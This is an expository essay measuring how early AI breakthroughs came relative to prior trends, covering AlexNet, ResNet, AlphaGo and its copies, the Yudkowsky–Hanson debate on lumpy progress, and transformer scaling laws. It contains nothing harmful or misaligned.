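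The digit result shows how misleading it can be to measure a breakthrough in years of progress. The record error rate was 0.40 percent in 2003 and 0.39 percent in 2006, an improvement of one digit in three years. At that rate, getting from 39 errors to 35 would have taken until 2018, so the 2010 result came eight years early. But those eight years depend on a difference of four digits, on a test with little room left for improvement. Chance alone would change the number of errors by about six if someone drew a fresh set of 10,000 digits.

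AlexNet's result was much clearer. The annual ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, gave every team about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and scored their programs on photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. In 2012 AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4 percent and the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2 percent, according to the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The 15.3 percent given in many accounts is the error rate of a version that also trained on additional ImageNet pictures.

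These results explain much of the disagreement over when the breakthrough happened. The date is 2009 if counted from the first speech network trained on graphics chips, or 2011 if counted from the first large gain. Lee's research was in speech recognition, which may be why accounts of his talks date the breakthrough to around 2009. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats the presentation of the AlexNet paper in December 2012 as the widely acknowledged starting point. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the speech results received far less attention than AlexNet.

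If a breakthrough must allow results that earlier methods were not reaching, 2012 is the best date. The best older method in the 2012 contest did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so the older methods were not approaching an error rate of 16.4 percent.

### How many years early was AlexNet?

The best error rate in the ImageNet competition was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011, a drop of 2.4 points. Another drop of that size would have brought it to 23.4 percent in 2012. AlexNet reached 16.4 percent that year, 7.0 points lower. At 2.4 points a year, those 7.0 points would have taken another 2.9 years, so AlexNet came about three years early.

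A straight line isn't a very plausible trend for an error rate, because it eventually goes below zero and because halving a small error is usually harder than cutting a large one by a percentage point. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore repeats the calculation with two other measures. The first is the logarithm of the error, which falls in a straight line if the error shrinks by a constant percentage each year. The second is the reciprocal, 1 divided by the error, which is the average number of photographs per mistake.

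| Measure | 2010 | 2011 | Yearly gain | Trend for 2012 | AlexNet | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (percent) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 2.4 | 23.4 | 16.4 | 7.0 / 2.4 = 2.9 |
| Logarithm of error (base 2) | 4.818 | 4.689 | 0.128 | 4.561 | 4.036 | 0.525 / 0.128 = 4.1 |
| Photographs per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 0.33 | 4.21 | 6.10 | 1.89 / 0.33 = 5.7 |

AlexNet was about three, four or six years ahead of the previous trend, depending on the measure. AI Impacts required ten years for a jump in its wider survey, so it concluded that AlexNet was not one.

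Two data points are too few to establish a trend, and AI Impacts conceded that the shape of the earlier curve was "entirely ambiguous". The result is also very sensitive to the 2011 score. If the winning error rate that year had been 26.6 percent instead of 25.8, AlexNet would have come ten years early on the reciprocal measure. Only four teams took part in 2011, and the second-best had an error rate of 31.0 percent. Without the winning team, error rates would have been rising and the calculation would have been meaningless.

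The contest's organisers also replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, so the three scores come from slightly different tests, but this does not matter much. Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran AlexNet on the 2010 test, where its error rate was 17.0 percent. The best earlier published result on that test was 25.7 percent, in 2011. Repeating the calculation with 28.2, 25.7 and 17.0 puts AlexNet between two and a half and five years early.

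A more serious problem for the verdict is that the older methods were improving slowly. Their best error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 26.2 percent in 2012. At that pace, one point a year, they would have needed nearly ten more years to reach AlexNet's 16.4 percent. The estimate rises to about 13 years if the trend is fitted to the logarithm of the error rate, and 17 if it is fitted to the reciprocal. These estimates use an error rate from AlexNet's own year, which AI Impacts' method does not allow, but that figure directly measures what researchers could do at the time without deep networks.

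AI Impacts applied its rule correctly, but the data can't rule out a jump of ten years or more. They do rule out a jump of thousands of years, like the atomic bomb's, at least on these measures. A longer record might have helped. An earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, had run since 2005, but it used only 20 categories and scored programs differently, so the two series can't be joined directly.

### The faster pace after 2012

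The error rate kept falling quickly after AlexNet:

| Year | Winner | Error (percent) | Fall from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs America and two US universities | 28.2 | |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8 | 9% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, a New York start-up | 11.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.66 | 43% |
| 2015 | Microsoft, Beijing (ResNet) | 3.57 | 46% |

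From 2012 to 2015 the error fell by an average of 40 percent a year, compared with 9 percent in the year before AlexNet. The categories stayed the same after 2012, so the later figures are easier to compare than the earlier ones. AlexNet came only about nine months early when measured against the later rate. The size of its lead in 2012 therefore matters less than the faster progress that followed, much as with the superconductors of 1987.

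Some of the faster progress came from having more people working on the problem, with faster chips, rather than from the method itself. Russakovsky and colleagues counted 21 teams in the first three contests combined, then 24 in 2013 alone and 36 in 2014. But the new teams joined because of AlexNet, and most of them used its approach. By 2014 almost every team entered a convolutional network.

Two experts who learned the categories and took the ImageNet test by hand provide a rough human standard. The better one got 5.1 percent of a sample of 1,500 photographs wrong. Five people without that practice, who tried the task for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), had a median error of 19 percent. Programs went from the beginners' level to the expert's in three years. The standard is based on very few people, so it is weak evidence of human ability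 in general.

A lower error rate in one contest does not necessarily mean that programs have become better at recognising images generally. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) examines this problem using ImageNet as its example. Vision researchers had the same doubt when they first saw AlexNet's results, but later work largely resolved it. For example, when the Microsoft team put its 2015 network into an existing system for locating objects in pictures, the system's score on a different benchmark rose by 28 percent.

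Progress slowed once little error remained. The winning error rate in 2017 was 2.25 percent, and the organisers then ended the classification contest, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

### How the method reached China

Deep learning first reached China through an American company. Seide and Li, who wrote Microsoft's 2011 speech paper with Yu, worked at the company's Beijing laboratory, which Lee had set up in 1998. Yu worked near Seattle, where two of Hinton's students had applied their networks to speech as interns. The Beijing result came about 20 months after the Toronto group presented its own. The two groups used different tests, and Microsoft's was much harder, so the gap isn't strictly a lag. Still, researchers in Beijing were working with the method more than a year before AlexNet made it famous.

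Baidu, the Chinese search company, recognised AlexNet's importance almost immediately. It had recently hired Kai Yu, who had been on the NEC team that won the first ImageNet contest with older methods. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), Yu offered about $12 million for Hinton and his two students, which led Hinton to form a company and auction it. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and the London start-up DeepMind bid for it in December 2012, less than two months after AlexNet was presented at a workshop in Florence. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million and chose Google.

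Baidu announced its own Institute of Deep Learning in January 2013, with Yu in charge, and opened a laboratory in California a few months later. In May 2015 it claimed a record ImageNet error of 4.58 percent. The organisers found that its team had sent far more attempts to the test server than the rules allowed, and they barred Baidu from the contest for a year. Extra attempts let a team adjust its program to the test, so the score is poor evidence of when Baidu caught up.

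The contest results give better dates. In 2013, about fourteen months after the Florence workshop, nine teams equalled or beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4 percent. They included groups in the United States, Singapore, the Netherlands and Britain, and a joint team from Microsoft Research and the Harbin Institute of Technology, which scored 16.1 percent. Because the contest was annual, some of these teams could have matched AlexNet months earlier. In 2014, just under two years after Florence, Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou reached 14.4 percent without a foreign partner.

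AlexNet was this easy to copy because the hardware was cheap and the method, code and data were available. Krizhevsky and colleagues described their network in detail and released the code that ran it on graphics chips, and the contest supplied the photographs. Training had taken five to six days on two gaming cards that sold for about $500 each. The 2013 winner, Clarifai, and another team that beat AlexNet each listed only one contributor. In this respect AlexNet was much more like the superconductor that any laboratory could make than like the atomic bomb.

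Sun Yat-sen University matched AlexNet two years later with an error of 14.4 percent, but Google had by then reached 6.66 percent. The first team in China to lead was at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, which reported an error of 4.94 percent in February 2015, the first result below the human expert's 5.1 percent. A Google team reported 4.82 percent five days later.

### ResNet and the meaning of "another country"

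That December the same Beijing group published the network that had won the 2015 contest. Researchers already knew that deeper networks tended to do better, but beyond a certain depth, extra layers made them worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that a 34-layer network made more mistakes than an 18-layer one, even on the pictures it had trained on. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed their input on unchanged, but training failed to find even that simple solution.

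To solve this, they added a shortcut around every few layers. If x is the input to a group of layers and F(x) is what those layers compute from it, an ordinary network passes on F(x), while a residual network, or ResNet, passes on F(x) + x. The layers then only have to learn a correction to their input. If no correction helps, training can push F(x) towards zero. The shortcuts add no parameters and almost no computation. With them, going from 18 layers to 34 reduced the share of wrong first guesses from 27.9 to 25.0 percent; without them, the share rose from 27.9 to 28.5 percent. The team then trained networks of 152 layers, and a combination of six networks won the contest.

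ResNet's advance was much clearer in depth than in accuracy. Google's 2015 entry, which used a different design without ResNet's shortcuts, came second with an error of 3.58 percent, only 0.01 percentage points behind. By that score alone, there was no lag. Google researchers then added shortcuts to their own design and reported an error of 3.08 percent in February 2016, less than three months after the ResNet paper.

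Whether China had caught up by then depends on whether research is credited to the country where it was done or to the home country of the laboratory's owner. The researchers behind ResNet worked or studied in China, but Microsoft owned the laboratory and paid for the research. By location, China took the lead in early 2015, a little over two years after AlexNet. By ownership, it did so in 2016, nearly four years after AlexNet, when a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security won the ImageNet classification contest with an error of 2.99 percent. The same institute's error in 2013 had been 26.2 percent, about what the best older methods achieved.

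It is also unclear which country led. Lee described the United States as the country of discovery, but AlexNet came from Canada and the record-setting digit-recognition network came from Switzerland. The United States was a follower in 2012 if judged by where the work was done. Within months, however, Google bought the Toronto team behind AlexNet, which helped it gain its early position.

Ownership did not decide who could use a published method. Any Chinese or American company could read the ResNet paper the day it appeared. Location mattered because it determined where people learned to do the work. Within about a year of the 2015 contest, all four ResNet authors had left Microsoft. Kaiming He went to Facebook in California. Jian Sun and Xiangyu Zhang joined Megvii, a face-recognition company in Beijing, and Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, a Chinese self-driving start-up. Momenta researchers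 and a colleague at Oxford won the last ImageNet classification contest in 2017.

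## AlphaGo and its copies, 2015 to 2018

The next deep-learning result to attract worldwide attention was in the board game Go. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. That March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one, and in May 2017 a newer version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first. In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a stronger program trained without any human games.

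### How the programs chose their moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player usually has about 250 possible moves, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal positions at roughly 10 to the power of 170. Chess programs look several moves ahead and score each resulting position with a formula. Nobody could write a good formula for Go, because the value of a stone depends on the whole board. The best Go programs instead played out thousands of partly random games from a position and counted the wins, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. These programs reached a strong amateur level.

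AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network. DeepMind trained a policy network on 30 million positions from human games to predict the next move, then improved it by having it play against itself. This network focused the search on a few promising moves. A value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position, so the search did not rely only on simulated games to evaluate it.

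AlphaGo Zero and its copies decide which move to explore next by giving each one a score. David Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, sets out the rule for his own program, KataGo:

score = V + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

V is the average value the search has found after this move, P is the probability the policy network gives the move, and c is a constant. N is the number of times the search has tried any move from this position, and n is the number of times it has tried this one. Suppose c is 1, P is 0.2 and N is 100. The move's bonus is 2 if it is untried and 0.2 if it has been tried nine times. The search therefore starts with the moves the network favours and drops them unless V is high.

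AlphaGo Zero used a single residual network, the design Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had published less than two years earlier, to produce both the move probabilities and the value. It started with random parameters and played against itself. Because the search looks ahead, the share of tries it gives each move is usually a better guide than the network's first guess. Training therefore pushed the network's probabilities (p) towards those shares (π) and its value estimate (v) towards the final result of the game (z), by reducing

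(v − z)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The improved network then guided a better search, which supplied better examples for the next round of training. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, describe a further check. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the current one and replaced it only if it won at least 55 percent.

DeepMind (2017) reported that after three days of training and about five million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie.

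### How much came from hardware and effort

Just before the Lee Sedol match, the policy researcher Miles Brundage examined in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* how much of AlphaGo's advantage came from a larger team and faster machines. Between 15 and 20 people had worked on AlphaGo, while one or two had worked on Darkforest, Facebook's rival program. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs. Brundage found no earlier program that used more than about 36 processors, apart from Darkforest, which used up to 64 GPUs.

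In DeepMind's own tests, Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, had an Elo rating of about 1,930. AlphaGo had a rating of about 2,200 with one GPU and about 3,170 with 280. A 200-point advantage means winning about three games in four. Roughly four-fifths of the gap between Crazy Stone and the largest AlphaGo therefore came from adding hardware.

The extra machines helped this much because AlphaGo's networks could make use of them, so four-fifths of the advance can't be credited to hardware alone. Crazy Stone might have gained far less from the same machines. DeepMind also found that its networks, without any look-ahead, played about as well as strong programs that simulated thousands of games. AlphaGo Zero weakens the hardware explanation further. It played on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and won 100 games to none against a version that had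 used 48.

Forecasts made before the match give some idea of how early AlphaGo was. In 2011 the Japanese programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted superhuman play in four years, which would make AlphaGo about a year late. Progress then slowed, so extending the trend in 2014 or 2015 would have given a later date. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that a program might need another ten years to beat a top professional, which would make AlphaGo eight years early. But he was not extending a measured trend, and other experts were less pessimistic. Michael Bowling, a specialist in game-playing programs, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most.

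Brundage thought AlphaGo was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule", and noted that Go programs had started improving quickly again before DeepMind's announcement because their developers were adding neural networks. A few years is the most reasonable estimate for the 2016 match, but it doesn't cover AlphaGo Zero, which passed the first AlphaGo by a wide margin less than two years later. DeepMind rated the version trained for 40 days at 5,185, about 2,000 points above the version that beat Fan Hui, although ratings based largely on a program's games against its own earlier versions tend to exaggerate progress.

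### Why chess looked smoother

Computer chess has a much steadier record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018, using ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. The largest jump, equal to four years of progress, came in 2008, when the association introduced faster computers and a much better program, Deep Rybka 3, at the same time. The average program on the list gained 120 points then, which suggests that the faster computers accounted for a good part of the jump.

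Progress looks smooth partly because the association measures it on standard hardware, which excludes projects like AlphaGo, where a company suddenly spends far more than anyone before it. The list also leaves out Deep Blue, the special-purpose IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Chess also left less room for the new method to improve on the old one, because programmers had been refining their formulas for judging positions for decades. In December 2017 DeepMind applied AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, to chess as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and drew the rest. That is equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points, or roughly two years of progress at the Swedish list's average rate.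 Critics complained that Stockfish had played with unfavourable settings, so the real lead may have been smaller. The advance was much larger in Go, where programmers had no good way to judge a position.

### The copies in Japan, China and the United States

The first copies came from people who already had Go programs or could hire those who did. In March 2016 the Japanese media company Dwango began a project with the University of Tokyo and the developers of Zen, then one of the strongest programs. That November their new version, DeepZenGo, won one of three even games against Cho Chikun, a 60-year-old former champion. In China, Tencent also started developing a program, Fine Art, in March 2016. A year later it won a computer tournament in Tokyo and then beat Ryo Ichiriki, one of Japan's best young professionals.

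Neither result equals a 4–1 victory over Lee Sedol. Fine Art gave better evidence of its strength in January 2018, when it beat Ke Jie after giving him a two-stone handicap. A single game is weak evidence, but no human could expect to give Ke Jie two stones and win. Tencent therefore matched the AlphaGo of March 2016 between 12 and 22 months after the Lee Sedol match.

AlphaGo Zero was easier to copy in one respect, because it needed no collection of human games. DeepMind published the method but not the code or the trained network. Within days Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, released Leela Zero, a version that volunteers trained on their own graphics cards. A Facebook team that included Yuandong Tian, who had built Darkforest, developed ELF OpenGo. In April 2018 it won all 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Facebook released the program on 2 May, six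 and a half months after DeepMind's announcement. Later that month another Tencent team released PhoenixGo, which follows the AlphaGo Zero design. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that Tencent also released a trained network.

| Program | Country | Nearest equal result | Lag | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepZenGo | Japan | Beat a former champion in one of three games, November 2016 | About 10 months after the AlphaGo announcement | One machine with four GPUs for play; training unknown |
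| Fine Art | China | Beat a strong professional, March 2017; beat Ke Jie with a handicap, January 2018 | 12 to 22 months after the Lee Sedol match | Unknown |
| ELF OpenGo | United States | Beat top professionals 20–0, April 2018 | About 6 months after the AlphaGo Zero paper | About 74 GPU-years |
| PhoenixGo | China | Released at about Leela Zero's level, May 2018 | At least 7 months after the AlphaGo Zero paper | Unknown |
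| Leela Zero | Belgium, with volunteers elsewhere | Overtook ELF OpenGo by mid-2019 | Up to about 20 months after the AlphaGo Zero paper | Donated GPU time |

These lags are approximate because none of the followers could play AlphaGo Zero. Tian and colleagues judged their program, ELF OpenGo, "arguably comparable" to the version DeepMind had trained for three days, not to the stronger 40-day version. They said PhoenixGo and Leela Zero played at a similar level, but ELF OpenGo had beaten an April 2018 version of Leela Zero by 980 games to 18. DeepMind had also retired AlphaGo from competition in May 2017, so after the paper that October its rivals were trying to match a fixed level of play.

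Facebook did not keep a reproducible record of how it trained the version of ELF OpenGo that beat the professionals, so the compute figure is for a model it later trained from scratch on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 TPU-years. The chips differ, so the two totals aren't directly comparable, but both were far beyond an ordinary university's budget. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that all the compute behind AlphaGo Zero, including early experiments, cost $10 million to $30 million. Facebook AI (2019) acknowledged that most researchers could not repeat its work even with the code.

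Leela Zero's volunteers partly got round this by training on games that Facebook's stronger networks had generated. This was an early form of distillation, the method Lee later expected Chinese companies to use on American language models. Because of this help, Leela Zero's eventual strength doesn't show how far volunteers could have got on their own.

The computing power needed to copy AlphaGo Zero then fell quickly. The first groups needed a large company's computers or hundreds of volunteers, but Wu reported that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. That took about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of what Facebook used for ELF OpenGo.

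### Yudkowsky and Hanson on lumpy progress

Progress is lumpy if a few large advances supply most of the gain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson had disagreed since 2008 about how lumpy AI progress would be, as part of a wider argument about whether one project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017).

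Hanson expected AI to need much accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts from many companies, which would stop any one laboratory from getting far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. It was also simpler than its predecessor, and Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years. He wrote that if others could not build AlphaGo Zero, they lacked either Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise.

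The copies weaken the last part of this argument, because Facebook built a program of roughly equal strength in about six months, using ordinary GPUs. But the copies also support Yudkowsky's point about simplicity, because a small team could build such a program from one network, a search procedure and a published paper. A laboratory using such a method could still pull far ahead, but once it published the method, its lead would last only a limited time.

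Yudkowsky also argues, in a passage quoted on the wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, that a technology can develop through many small improvements and still jump in performance. His example is AlphaGo, which contained little that was new compared with earlier AI yet broke the trend in playing strength. This is a good reply to anyone who infers smooth performance from a long list of precursors, although the break in trend is less sharp because other Go programs were already improving with neural networks in early 2016.

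Hanson answered that one large gain should barely change anyone's estimate of how gains are distributed, just as one big earthquake is little evidence of how often big earthquakes occur. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. Whether he is right depends on how rare such gains were expected to be. If one theory predicts a gain this large once a decade on average and a lumpier theory predicts two, the chance of at least one in ten years is 63 percent under the first and 86 percent under the second. Someone who started with even odds should raise the lumpier theory to only 58 percent after seeing at least one such gain in that time, and to 69 percent after seeing at least two. But if the less lumpy theory predicts one such gain a century, seeing one should raise the lumpier theory from 50 to 90 percent.

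Hanson regards large gains as uncommon but not new. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he accepted that AlphaGo was a lump but said it fitted the pattern of the previous 70 years of computing. He has also argued that a Go program, like an ordinary software product, has a narrow range of abilities. One innovation can sometimes make a big difference to such a product, although most of the value usually comes from many small ones. He expects steadier progress in an AI able to do most of the work in an economy, because it would combine a huge number of abilities. AlphaGo Zero can't settle this part of the dispute, since it could only play Go.

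### The citation test

In 2018 Hanson proposed a test of whether progress in machine learning was unusually lumpy. Larger advances should attract more citations, so if a few advances made up most of the progress, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations.

The comparison has to adjust for some fields citing more than others. Hanson relied on a finding in a *Science* review from that March. Researchers divided each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year, so a paper with 50 citations in a field averaging 10 scores 5, as does one with 10 in a field averaging 2. After this adjustment, most disciplines have almost the same citation distribution. Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit it too, and said a clearly more unequal distribution could change his mind.

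Readers objected that companies keep their most valuable research secret, so nobody can cite it. Hanson replied that people who thought AI was advancing in jumps were pointing to published results. His reply was fair in 2018, when DeepMind had published AlphaGo Zero's method in detail, but it becomes less convincing as companies stop publishing how their best models work.

Hanson himself raised a more damaging objection, that citations might reflect an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. One field's three main advances might improve results by 100, 10 and 1 percent, while another's improve them by 3, 2 and 1 percent. If researchers in both fields give most of their citations to the best paper and fewer to the next, citations will look equally unequal in both, even though the first field is much lumpier. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence that fields differ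 in lumpiness.

The near-identical distributions make the rank explanation more plausible than he allowed. It would be surprising if advances in mathematics and medicine had the same spread of sizes. A habit, shared across fields, of citing papers that already have many citations would explain the pattern more simply, and the *Science* review also describes this habit. In the 2019 interview, Hanson allowed that lumpiness might vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense" without showing up in citations. If so, an ordinary citation distribution for machine learning would be weak evidence about whether its progress was lumpy. An unusually unequal distribution would be stronger evidence, though a fast-growing field might have one for other reasons.

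Citations also measure how useful a paper is to other researchers, which can differ from how much it improved results. The ResNet paper became one of the most cited in science, yet its network only narrowly won the 2015 ImageNet contest. A single advance may also depend on several papers that each achieve little separately. Engineers built the atomic bomb, for example, by combining many improvements that had produced no explosion on their own.

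Hanson suggested using the value of patents as a more direct measure. But Lee said the originators of deep learning never patented it, and if that is right, patent data would miss the field's most important advance.

Wu removed six groups of improvements from KataGo, one group at a time, and measured how much longer the program then had to train to reach the same strength. Each group's compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much compute the program needs without it. The gains ranged from 1.25 to 1.65, and their product is about 9.1. The largest supplied less than a quarter of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Wu's test runs lasted only about two days, and he thought the true total was higher. At least this part of the progress after AlphaGo Zero's large advance came in the small steps Hanson expected.

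## The transformer and GPT-3, 2017 to 2022

Language models seem to have advanced less evenly than KataGo. The most detailed attempt to account for their efficiency gains up to 2023 attributes most of the gains to two changes. The larger was the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017. Lee later added the transformer to his count of breakthroughs.

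### What the transformer replaced

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Before 2017 the strongest language models were recurrent networks, which process a passage one word at a time. After each word, the network updates a list of numbers called its state:

new state = f(old state, new word)

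The state has a fixed length, which limits how much of the earlier text it can preserve. The most successful design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), dates from 1997 and adds learned controls over how much of the old state carries over at each update. Even so, a name in the first line can affect the 500th word only if some trace of it survives hundreds of updates. The updates also have to happen in order, so a graphics chip can't do them all at once.

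The transformer has no running state. Its layers connect each word directly to the others through a calculation called attention. For every word, a layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a word, the layer multiplies that word's query by another word's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score s for the pair. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

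weight = exp(s / √d) / (sum of exp(s / √d) over all the words available)

Here d is the length of the query. The updated word is the average of all the values, using these weights. For example, in "The waiter dropped the tray because it was hot", the scores for "it", divided by √d, might be 3 for "tray", 1 for "waiter" and 0 for "dropped". If those were the only words, the weights would be 84, 11 and 4 percent, and the updated "it" would consist mostly of information about the tray.

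During training, a computer can do these calculations for every word in a passage at once. But doubling the length of a passage roughly quadruples the number of word pairs.

In its first results, the transformer beat the best earlier systems on a standard test of English-to-German translation by about two points on a 100-point scale, a gain that did not look like a turning point.

### Scaling laws

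In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a transformer's errors shrink predictably as developers add parameters, training text and compute. They measured errors by the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, averaged over many words. A loss of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 5 percent, and a loss of 2 to about 14 percent.

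A scaling law is a curve fitted to such measurements. The simplest version relates loss L to compute C:

L = E + A / C^α

E is the loss that remains however large the model, because no model can predict text perfectly. A sets the height of the curve, and α sets how quickly the loss falls. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted this curve to small transformers and LSTMs, and found an α of 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 19 percent of the avoidable loss (L minus E) in a transformer and 14 percent in an LSTM. This difference compounds, so halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM.

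Developers also have to decide how to divide the compute between a larger model and more text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Under Kaplan's rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that both should grow at about the same rate, or 3.2 times each in this example. They demonstrated this with Chinchilla, which beat a DeepMind model four times its size that had used the same compute.

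Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to using small test models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and not adjusting a training setting for model size. Correcting the error produced one of the two largest gains in this period.

DeepMind's fitted formula shows what the mistake cost:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 2.00, of which 0.06 comes from its limited size and 0.25 from its limited training text. A model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with about a third of the compute.

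### Two changes and a 3,360-fold gain

Researchers can also use compute-equivalent gains, which Wu measured for parts of KataGo, to compare two kinds of network. If an LSTM needs 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach a loss that a transformer reaches with 10^17, the transformer's gain is 8. Researchers had often treated each improvement's gain as fixed. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether it changes with the amount of compute.

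They first took a small modern transformer and replaced its newer components with older ones. Most of the newer components gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplied together, the separate gains from the LSTM to the modern transformer come to 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold because the improvements partly overlap. The ninefold total for KataGo also comes from multiplying separate gains, so it may be too high for the same reason.

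They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. The transformer's gain was 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower, harder level. Undoing four of the later improvements to the transformer barely changed its α, so those improvements help by about the same factor at any scale. Extending the curves puts the transformer's gain at about 77 for the compute typical of notable models in 2017. For 2023, they estimated a total gain over the LSTM of 3,360, made up as follows:

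| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total gain (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance of size and text to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. By this count, two changes supplied 88 percent of the progress, which makes it very lumpy.

The figure of 3,360 is much less certain than the ranking because it is extrapolated to training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 100,000 times larger than the experiments. If the difference between the two values of α is 25 percent smaller or larger than measured, the total falls to 485 or rises to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to match the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP. In either case, the two changes still account for most of the gain. The Chinchilla figure also depends on developers having followed Kaplan's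 rule and then switched, which is unclear for many models.

A second weakness is that researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The experiments also did not test the effect of training data, which a September 2026 article by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han credits with most of the progress in this kind of training.

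An Epoch AI study in 2024 had estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold, using published results rather than new experiments. That leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data or many small improvements could account for it, but the 2024 estimate may also be too high. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that it could be about ten times too high, because developers with more compute also tend to use better methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

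Compute for notable models grew about 4.1 times a year, so the transformer's 77-fold gain in 2017 equalled about three years of growth, and its 352-fold gain in 2023 equalled about four. On compute alone, then, the transformer came about three years early. Improvements to recurrent networks would have shortened that lead, but their poor fit with graphics chips, which a count of operations leaves out, would have lengthened it. Three years is similar to the lowest estimate for AlexNet, but there is good reason to count the transformer as a breakthrough, because recurrent networks were falling further behind it.

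### How one idea can produce a smooth trend

A single invention can look like years of steady progress if its efficiency gain grows with compute. Suppose the gain is C^0.2, where C is compute in arbitrary units. The gain is about 16 when C is 10^6 and 100 when C is 10^10. If developers quadruple their compute every year, the gain rises by 32 percent a year and takes between six and seven years to go from 16 to 100. A chart of efficiency over those years would show a smooth exponential trend, which most people would read as a stream of inventions even though the only invention came before the chart began.

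The measured rate of progress depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network works on each token. As compute grows, the efficiency of these models rises by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

At 10^16 FLOP, all the changes together may have been worth only a factor of about 20, so a university group that copied every published method would have gained far less from them than a company with a large computing budget. If growth in compute slowed, part of what now looks like progress in methods would slow too.

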